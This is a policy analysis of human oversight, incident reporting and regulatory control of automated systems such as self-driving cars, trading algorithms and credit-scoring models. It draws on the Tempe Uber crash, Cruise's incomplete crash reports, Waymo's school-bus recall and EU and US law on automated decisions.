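| An order placed in microseconds | Too slow for each order, though staff can stop the algorithm | Possible, but usually worthwhile only if something looks wrong | Yes |
| A loan decided in minutes | Yes | Yes, and the lender can reverse it | Yes |

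An algorithm that sends an order every 100 microseconds sends about 10,000 orders in the second or so a person needs to react. People can control it only through limits they set beforehand and a switch that stops everything. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes correcting single outputs in real time from using data from many decisions to redesign or retrain a system. It adds a separate layer of oversight for staff who enforce laws and contracts.

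### The operator in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system (ADS) killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The ADS detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path correctly.

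The ADS recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking by one second, to avoid reacting to false alarms and to let the human operator take over. But the operator had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time.

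The operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber had rewarded her for good performance. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people watch a machine less carefully because it seldom fails. Research in several industries has found that people detect failures less reliably when failures are rare. Making an ADS more reliable can therefore make the person supervising it less effective.

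Uber had also weakened supervision. Five months before the crash, it had removed the second operator from its cars and left the remaining one to log events on a tablet as well as watch the road. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the videos. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and installed cameras that raise an alert when the operator looks away for several seconds.

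### How long drivers need to take over

A Level 3 car does not need constant supervision, so the person in the driver's seat may watch a film until the system asks them to drive. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how long this handover takes. In one analysis of 520 cases, the mean time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies and averaged 2.72 seconds. Manufacturers' reports on 1,143 takeovers gave a much shorter average of 1.14 seconds. Drivers in real cars can respond quite differently from those in simulators.

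Drivers also need time to regain control of a car after switching to manual driving. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* reports that, across 540 takeovers, drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to press the button that switched to manual driving and another 3.89 seconds to regain control. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 195 metres in the combined time. The slowest driver took 21.2 seconds to regain control after pressing the button.

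A warning time based on the average would therefore be too short for many drivers. But Liang and colleagues found that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. They suggest that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer, though they think this needs more research. In road tests of two cars, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* found that the request to take over came only about half a second before the car left its lane. Only a driver already watching the road could use such a warning.

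In autumn 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group proposed changes to the UN rules for this handover. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the ADS would have to keep the vehicle under safe control until the handover was complete and give up control gradually. When the handover began, it would also have to switch off any film it was showing. If the driver had not properly engaged within the time allowed, the ADS would bring the vehicle to a safe state. This is the right principle because the car then does not depend on the driver responding.

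### What remote staff can do

A driverless taxi has nobody aboard to take over, but it may have staff in a control centre. In an October 2026 paper for the UN working group, Britain sorted their work into four categories, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises:

| | What the remote person does | Who is driving |
|---|---|---|
| Remote termination | Disables the automated features until someone lifts the order | Nobody, once the vehicle has stopped |
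| Remote fleet management | Observes the vehicles | The ADS |
| Remote assistance | Gives the ADS information | The ADS |
| Remote driving | Steers, accelerates and brakes from a distance | The remote person |

Remote assistance suits problems that can wait. A driverless taxi might stop at a lane full of traffic cones and send a request to cross the centre line. An employee checks the camera images and approves the request, but the taxi still has to find a gap and avoid oncoming cars.

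Remote staff cannot prevent a sudden collision. If the video reaches them a fifth of a second late and they respond as quickly as the average driver in the takeover research, a taxi at 50 km/h travels about 40 metres before they act. They also cannot help a passenger out of a damaged car, and they can do nothing if the connection fails.

The number of staff matters too. If 50 taxis each need two minutes of help once an hour, two people can just about manage. If a power cut puts out the traffic lights and all 50 need help at once, the last taxi waits 48 minutes. An approver should therefore ask what the vehicle does when no help arrives. Britain's paper raises this question too and suggests possible new requirements. In the United States, NHTSA has listed remote assistance as a possible chapter of its updated guidance.

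### Reviewers and the machine's advice

A loan officer has minutes rather than seconds, but more time does not guarantee a better check. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional saw 12 pairs of job or loan applicants and chose one person from each pair. The applicants were volunteers who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of the people they chose had done in that task.

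One group worked alone, another received recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the last received them from a discriminatory model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one. Those who worked alone tended to favour women, but those with the discriminatory model favoured men.

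Participants often rejected the model's advice, but they did not single out its discriminatory recommendations. Even when the model clearly favored one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by following all the advice. The payments were only a few euros, so people might take more care with real loans. In follow-up interviews, though, participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own views on fairness.

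HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which people choosing candidates for interview copied the bias of simulated AI recommendations. According to *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), an earlier study found that experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when both had a high-quality AI, apparently because they stopped making an effort. In lending, *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites evidence that most overrides of credit models are either no better than random or favour groups that already have an advantage.

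### Does requiring oversight make things worse?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. If people cannot provide the oversight required, the rules reassure the public without making the algorithm any safer. They also shift blame from the managers and suppliers who designed the system to front-line staff who have little control over it.

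Green's main example is a Wisconsin case in which the state's highest court let judges use a risk score in sentencing as long as they exercised their own discretion. There is no reason to use the score if it should not change the sentence, and if it should, the judge's discretion does not protect anyone from a bad score. Green thinks an algorithm that needs frequent correction should be improved or dropped.

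The Tempe investigation lends some support to the point about blame. The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor supervision and risk assessment as contributing factors, although Uber had designed the operator's job.

The best evidence for the other side comes from child welfare. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied staff who took calls about possible abuse or neglect and used a tool's risk scores to help decide which ones to investigate. A fault made some of the scores wrong, and the staff's freedom to contradict the tool reduced the harm. They could still see the correct family history in their own records, which probably helped a great deal. *Man and machine* (2026) reports that some judges also beat an algorithm, and that extra information about the cases helped researchers predict those judges' decisions but not the decisions of judges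 who did worse.

Explanations might help reviewers, but the evidence conflicts. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong advice more. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, a November 2026 laboratory experiment on parole decisions, found that people made fairer decisions when given an explanation of how biased a recommendation was. Its participants were not experts, so the result may not carry over to parole boards or banks.

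Gaube and colleagues accept that poorly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They propose making oversight someone's assigned job, with training, time and suitable tools, and judging it by how much harm it prevents. Like Green, they reject the assumption that adding a person is enough. The evidence so far supports Green's view of the typical reviewer. Review is most likely to work when the reviewer has information the model lacks or can check the data it used, and an approver should ask for proof that the review works.

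### The right to challenge a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A lender can still automate such decisions if a contract requires it, a law permits it or the customer has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the customer can ask for a person to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

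The word "solely" may let a company avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve". The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 can therefore still apply when a bank employee merely follows the score.

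In February 2025, the same court ruled on how companies must explain automated decisions. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), explains that a company must describe how it used a person's data clearly enough for that person to understand and challenge the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, and it may be better to show how far different data would have changed the outcome. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

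American lenders have a narrower duty, which applies whether a person or software makes the decision. Within 30 days of receiving a completed application, they must notify a refused applicant and either give the specific main reasons or explain how to get them. "You did not reach our minimum score" is not specific enough. But under the official commentary, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" is an acceptable reason. If the lender used a credit report, the applicant can get a free copy and dispute errors in it. The rules do not give applicants a right to have a person reconsider the decision.

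Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its version of Article 22. For most personal data, a company no longer needs one of the three special grounds to automate a serious decision. It must still tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for human intervention. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records, remain tightly restricted. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", so a token click should not count as involvement. Ministers can specify what is meaningful.

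In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act left the GDPR unchanged, but they postponed duties for credit models, including the human oversight that Article 14 of the Act requires for high-risk systems. Article 86 of the Act lets people ask for an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision even if a human made the final choice, a right the GDPR does not clearly guarantee.

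### One refused loan

Suppose Daniel applies for a loan of €8,000. The bank uses a simple scorecard with a pass mark of 60, and he gets 43.

| Input | What the bank's records show | Points | Possible change | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card balance | 92% of a €5,000 limit | 2 out of 25 | Reduce it to 30% | 58 |
| Missed payments | One, in March | 12 out of 30 | Remove it | 61 |
| Time in current job | 5 months | 5 out of 20 | Reach a year | 48 |
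| Monthly income | €2,600 | 24 out of 25 | None | 43 |

The bank could give a rejected applicant a list of the inputs that lowered his score the most: card balance, missed payments and time in his job. The list would be accurate but would probably mislead him. He might spend €3,100 paying off most of his card, apply again and still miss the pass mark by two points.

Daniel has never missed a payment. The missed payment in March belongs to another man with the same name. The words "missed payments" might make him suspicious, but he needs to know which payment the bank means and where the record came from. Correcting that entry alone would get him the loan.

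A useful explanation would therefore give the data the bank used, their source and the changes that would have reversed the decision. If the missed payment had been real, the bank could have told him that paying down his card and reaching a year in the job would bring his score to 63. For a learned model, the bank can find such combinations by rerunning it with different inputs. The bank should suggest only changes a person can make, and say how long its answer holds, because a retrained model may score him differently.

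This kind of explanation could lead some applicants to borrow from a friend to clear their card for a day, and it does not show whether the rule itself is reasonable. Suppose Daniel's five months have been in a permanent government job, and he taught for ten years before that. His record is correct, but he has a good argument that the model is wrong about him. To contest the decision, he needs a reviewer who can consider facts outside the scorecard, because running the same data through the same model will produce 43 again.

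### Investigating a whole system

Daniel cannot tell whether the bank has mixed up thousands of other files or whether its model rejects good borrowers from one group more often than from another. To find out, somebody has to examine many decisions together, much as investigators look beyond one driver after a crash.

The Tempe investigation is a good model, partly because the NTSB used more than one record. The ADS had logged when it detected the woman and how it classified her. Investigators could compare its figures for the car's movement with data from Volvo, the car's manufacturer. The operator told them she had been using the work tablet before the crash, but the tablet's log showed no activity. The streaming company's records showed what her phone was playing.

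They also had evidence of what Volvo's emergency braking would have done if Uber had not switched it off while its own ADS was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with the braking on, using 20 variations of the woman's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the crash on a closed course with a standard Volvo and a dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot.

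The agency is independent of the companies and the regulators, so it could criticise NHTSA and the state of Arizona as well as Uber. It does not assign legal blame, and American law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. This probably makes it easier for companies to cooperate. American finance has no close equivalent. The SEC, for example, investigated Knight Capital's losses under a rule it had written itself.

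An examiner investigating Daniel's bank would need the data as they stood on the day of the decision, the exact version of the model, the pass mark and any changes staff made. Running the model again should give 43. If it does, the examiner can correct the record of the missed payment and see whether the decision changes. If the bank kept only the word "refused", nobody can tell whether the data or the model was at fault. Vehicles need similar records, and approval rules increasingly require them.

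Some systems are harder to rerun than others. An AI agent built on a language model may give different answers to the same question, so the bank must keep the original answer and the examiner should repeat the question many times. If the agent refuses a customer in only 30 of 100 runs, the original refusal was largely due to chance. An examiner can replay a trading algorithm on recorded prices only until it places an order that differs from the original, because the recorded prices cannot react to the new order.

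### Testing whether the human check is real

The time a reviewer has for each decision is the easiest thing to check. A fraud analyst who must clear 400 blocked payments in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each, including the time to open the file. That may be enough to recognise a payment to the customer's usual supermarket, but not to phone the customer.

The approver can ask what information the reviewer has that the model did not use, and whether the reviewer sees it before the recommendation. The child welfare staff, for example, had their own records. A reviewer who sees only a score and a list of influential inputs can do little except agree or guess.

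Reviewers' authority depends on more than an override button. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers know they may overrule the system, train on cases where it is known to be wrong, and face no career penalty for slowing down the work. An approver can check whether overturning a decision takes more forms or signatures than approving it, and what happened to the reviewers who overturned decisions most often.

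The rate of overturned decisions is harder to interpret. Regulators' guidance treats constant agreement as a sign of rubber-stamping, but frequent disagreement is not proof of quality. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a study of 15 service companies linked more exceptions by managers to worse hires. Suppose a model makes 1,000 decisions, of which 50 are wrong:

| Reviewer | Decisions overturned | Errors corrected | New errors | Errors at the end |
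|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Overturns at random | 40 | 2 | 38 | 86 |
| Checks the files | 40 | 30 | 10 | 30 |

The last two reviewers have the same rate, but one makes the results much worse and the other much better. To tell them apart, the company can plant decisions it knows are wrong among the real ones and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 30 out of 50, their true catch rate is probably between 45% and 74%. The company also has to plant correct decisions, or a reviewer who overturns everything would get a perfect score.

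This works best for errors of fact, such as another man's missed payment in Daniel's file. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that the correct outcome is often unknown, especially when the dispute is about fairness. The company can then compare the decisions of people working alone with those of people who see the model's advice, and check whether reviewers defer to it more for some groups of applicants. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* calls for the law to require tests of human oversight. Until it does, an approver can still ask for the results, and refuse to count a human reviewer as a safeguard if the company has never tested them.

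## Monitoring, changing and withdrawing a system in service

In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted other road users' behaviour, and some of the cars began driving past stopped school buses. Any approval based on earlier tests would have missed this. A system's surroundings also change. Cities rebuild junctions, borrowers lose their wages when employers close, and rival firms launch algorithms that alter a market. Approvers therefore need to learn what happens in service, decide which changes require them to review the approval, and be able to stop a system that has become dangerous.

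### What the UN rules ask for after approval

The UN's new rules on automated driving systems require manufacturers to report "critical" and "significant" occurrences and vehicles to record safety-relevant data, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Under the older UN rules for automated lane keeping, the recorder logs the time whenever the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over or begins an emergency manoeuvre. One fault Britain finds in the new rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, is that they don't require a record of when remote staff disable a vehicle's automated features.

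Under the EU's existing approval rules, manufacturers must report critical collisions without delay. A collision is critical if the ADS was active and somebody needed medical attention, an airbag deployed or the damage exceeded a threshold. Manufacturers have a month to report other problems they need to fix, and they also report once a year. In the United States, companies have five days to report a serious crash to NHTSA and file monthly reports on many lesser ones.

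Dangerous driving that causes no crash is harder to define. Wording proposed for the UN guidance, listed by UNECE, would count it as a performance issue if it affected the system's ability to drive within its operational design domain and either posed an unreasonable risk or went beyond expected variation. The same proposal would remove "a reduction in safety margins" from the list of examples. Another would change the list of maintenance problems that companies are "expected" to report into examples of what such problems "could include" (UNECE). There is a case for the softer wording because guidance cannot create new duties, but it gives manufacturers more room to decide that an early sign of trouble is not worth reporting.

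In October 2026 the European Commission proposed changes in the other direction. They include measurable criteria for each class of occurrence, a plan for recovering from fleet-wide failures, and an explicit link from reported problems to a review of the approval.

### What the early-warning scores mean

The Commission also wants companies to report leading indicators, such as near misses and risky behaviour, which tend to come before crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Commission tested some of these indicators on a US dataset of everyday driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead (distance headway) scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832.

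These scores work like the ones bank validators use for default models. Headway's score of 0.883 means that a random crash rates as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, an alarm with that score could catch 80% of crashes while wrongly flagging 20% of normal driving. With a score of 0.832, it could catch about 75% and wrongly flag about 25%.

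Crashes, like fraud, are too rare for either indicator to work as an alarm for individual cases. If one stretch of driving in 100,000 ends in a crash, the headway alarm would catch eight of the 10 crashes in a million stretches and raise about 200,000 false alarms. The headway indicator would work much better for comparing software releases. If the share of flagged stretches rose from 20% to 22% over 10,000 stretches, the increase would be five standard deviations, which is too large to attribute to chance.

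That would show that the cars were driving closer to other vehicles, but not that they would crash more often. The scores come from human drivers, and a machine that reacts faster may be able to follow more closely without added danger. Some faults also leave both indicators unchanged. For example, a car that illegally passes a school bus may not affect either one, because the road ahead is usually clear.

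### Cruise leaves out the dragging

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to about 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

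The car recorded all this, and Cruise staff had seen the dragging on video by the next morning. That day they met officials from NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise later hired to investigate, found that the staff had planned to play the whole video without explaining it. Internet problems interrupted the playback, and nobody mentioned the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of two written reports to NHTSA, one due within a day and a fuller one due after ten days.

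The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, it suspended Cruise's driverless permits because the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide two days later. On 7 November it recalled 950 vehicles for a software update that would keep a car still after a crash like this one. In 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million settlement to NHTSA over the incomplete reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

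Cruise's own monitoring detected the problem within hours, but regulators relied on the company to tell them what it had found. If companies had to send the raw recording with their first report of any injury crash, they would have much less chance to leave something out.

Counting crashes would have been too slow a way to find the fault. Cruise estimated that, without the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless cars had covered about 5 million miles, so the chance of even one such crash by then was between 5% and 39%. Engineers could have found the fault earlier by testing what the car did after hitting someone.

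### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars have a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the August 2025 release, a car could stop for a school bus, classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on while children were still boarding.

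| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | The release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | First known case, found by Waymo's own monitoring |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides on an urgent fix |
| 5–17 November | The fix reaches all 3,067 vehicles |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car with the fix passes a school bus in Austin |
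| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate |

Waymo's monitoring detected the first case within days, and its engineers found the cause in October after noticing an increase in cases. Waymo fixed the last vehicle eight weeks after the first known case. NHTSA learned of the problem from the news. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites a media report of an incident in Atlanta as the reason for the investigation and lists no reports from the manufacturer. The standing order requires manufacturers to report crashes, and there had been none.

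The Austin school district kept its own count of incidents with the help of cameras on its buses. By late November it had written to Waymo about 19 of them and asked the company to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times. The head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had done so and whether it planned a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). The Star reported that Waymo refused to stop (*NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, 2026). Waymo believed its updated cars did better than human drivers around school buses (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

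School Bus Fleet reports that Austin recorded thousands of stop-arm violations that school year, the vast majority by human drivers. A competent and careful driver stops for a school bus, so doing better than the average human driver is weak evidence that an automated vehicle is safe enough.

The January incident had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop. The car sent a query to a remote employee in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The employee answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human-driven vehicles passed the same bus. Correcting the driving software could not prevent the employee's mistake, and a company that monitored only its software would miss it.

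The case is still open. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA's new query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential and that Waymo reports no citations since March. The NTSB is also investigating, and the safety researcher Philip Koopman expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

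A majority of incidents after the fix does not show that the fix failed, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, whereas the fix has been in place for about a year. Suppose there were 10 incidents in the 8 school weeks before the fix and 20 in the 35 school weeks after it. Two-thirds of the incidents would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen by more than half. To judge the fix, NHTSA needs to know how often the cars met a stopped school bus in each period. Even a large fall in the rate would not explain why cars were still passing stopped buses months later.

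Waymo handled two later faults more cautiously. When its cars drove into standing water on faster roads, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a remedy, according to NHTSA (2026). When cars entered closed construction zones on freeways, it restricted freeway driving before deciding on a recall (NHTSA, 2026). A similar precaution, avoiding streets near schools for two short periods a day, would have protected children during the weeks when Waymo knew about the earlier fault but had not fixed it.

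### How many miles before the data show a change?

Suppose a company knows its fleet's usual incident rate from years of driving, and an update doubles it. Engineers wait until the fleet has driven far enough to expect 10 incidents at the old rate, and they raise an alarm at 16 or more. If nothing has changed, luck alone will produce 16 about 5% of the time. If the rate has doubled, they should expect 20 incidents and will raise the alarm about 84% of the time. The distance they need is

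miles = 10 ÷ old rate per mile

Waymo's fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week when NHTSA opened its investigation. At that pace, with invented rates in the first two rows and roughly Waymo's own rate in the third, the wait would be:

| Incident | Old rate per million miles | Miles needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden hard braking | 20 | 500,000 | 2 days |
| Illegally passing a school bus | 0.5 | 20 million | 10 weeks |
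| Crash with a serious injury | 0.01 | 1 billion | Nearly 10 years |

In every row, about 10 extra incidents occur before the engineers can expect to detect that the rate has doubled. The best argument for leading indicators, despite their weaknesses, is that it is acceptable to find a fault through 10 extra episodes of hard braking but not through 10 extra serious injuries.

Installing the update on only a tenth of the fleet would spread the same number of extra incidents needed for detection over ten times as long. This is still worth doing because engineers can investigate single incidents in the meantime. A car that stops for a school bus and then drives on has clearly done something wrong, and engineers can look for the cause without waiting for 16 examples.

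Frequent checks bring more false alarms. A company that ran a separate test every week, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would raise two or three false alarms a year. Cutting that rate to 1% would require driving about 60% farther for roughly the same chance of detecting a doubling.

### When an update needs new approval

An authority could require new approval for every change. This would have given an outsider a chance to catch the fault in Waymo's August release, but it would also have delayed the repair, which Waymo began installing six days after deciding on it. The company knew of 12 related citations over about seven weeks. At that rate, a 30-day wait for approval would have meant about seven more citations. Companies would probably also submit changes in batches, which makes it harder to tell which change caused a problem.

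Type approval traditionally works more like the second option, in which only major changes need new approval. The manufacturer tells the authority about a modification, and the authority decides whether it could affect safety enough to need more tests. This avoids unnecessary tests for changes such as a new welcome screen, but it can be hard to decide which changes are major. Waymo's August release altered how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour, and the harm came from how those predictions affected an older feature for buses. Someone who judged the update by its purpose could easily have overlooked its effect on how the cars behaved around school buses.

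Under the third option, the manufacturer and the authority agree in advance on what the company may change, which tests every release must pass and which results would stop it. The US Food and Drug Administration already allows such plans for medical devices that use AI. Good releases and urgent repairs can go out quickly, and the company cannot lower the pass mark to meet a deadline. But the tests cover only situations that somebody thought to include. They would have caught the August fault only if the simulated car had waited beside a school bus long enough to decide that it was in the way.

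Pre-agreed limits seem the best choice for a fleet whose software changes often, provided the authority adds new scenarios after every serious incident, including those at other companies. Changes outside the limits, such as driving in snow for the first time, should still need new approval. In an emergency, the agreement could let a company restrict its service at once, install the repair after a short set of tests and send the authority the full results later.

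### Faster reports and automatic halts in finance

Financial firms in the EU must report major IT incidents much faster than carmakers must report most faults. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, a firm must send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than a day after becoming aware of it. A fuller report follows within three days and a final one within a month. Like the American crash reports, these rules can miss a system that does harm while working normally, such as a lending model that wrongly refuses thousands of people without any IT failure.

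Trading firms must also test an algorithm again after a material change, but they decide for themselves whether it passes. Unlike road transport, finance has an automatic halt. American exchanges normally stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20% they close for the day. An exchange can also cut off a single firm whose orders are out of control, and nobody has to establish the cause first in either case.

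Such a halt works because the exchange can act on one number, and stopping everyone for 15 minutes does little harm. A driverless fleet that stopped wherever it was could block ambulances. During a power cut in San Francisco, some Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights and held up traffic (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). A fleet therefore needs a plan for getting its cars out of the way, and the Commission presumably wants its recovery plans to include one.

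### Who can stop a system

| Who | What they can stop | How fast | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Any or all of its service | The same day | Its own judgement |
| California's DMV | Driverless permits in the state | Immediately, once it decides | Danger to the public, or misrepresented safety information |
| NHTSA | A defective system, through a recall | Often months | A defect that poses an unreasonable risk |
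| An approval authority under the UN rules | The type approval | Untested | Vehicles that no longer conform to the approval |
| An exchange | One firm or the whole market | Seconds | Orders out of control, or a fall in prices |

The NTSB is missing from the table because it can only make recommendations, though companies typically adopt them (Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026)). Britain plans similar independent inspectors for automated vehicles. The law firm Stewarts wants them to publish their documents during an investigation, as the NTSB does, so that injured people and bereaved families can follow it.

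The UN treaty lets a country bar vehicles approved abroad if they do not conform to their approval. A system that conforms but proves dangerous is harder to deal with. EU law lets national authorities act against any vehicle that poses a serious risk, even if it complies with the rules. The Commission's proposal to link incident reports to approval reviews would help outside the EU.

In the Cruise case, a state acted first, but a federal bill could weaken states' power to do so. Smart Cities Dive reports that a draft of the SELF DRIVE Act would stop states from regulating vehicles whose makers have a safety case on file with NHTSA, though it might still allow rules for vehicles already in use. The bill advanced in committee by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026. Unless Congress also gave NHTSA the power to suspend a fleet within days, the country could lose its fastest outside check on these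 vehicles.

Suspending a whole fleet can also lead to more crashes. At the injury-crash rates Waymo publishes, replacing 2 million of its miles a week with ordinary human driving would lead to about six more injury crashes a week. Some passengers would take a bus or stay at home, so the real number would be lower. This favours narrow suspensions where they can remove the danger, such as a ban near schools at certain hours or on freeways with roadworks. When a company has hidden information, as Cruise did, the authority can no longer trust its account of how far the danger extends, so suspending the whole fleet is easier to justify.

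The evidence an authority needs should also depend on how long its order lasts. It could suspend a service for two weeks based on one alarming video, because it can lift the order if the company explains what happened. It should have to establish the cause and give the company a chance to reply before withdrawing an approval permanently.
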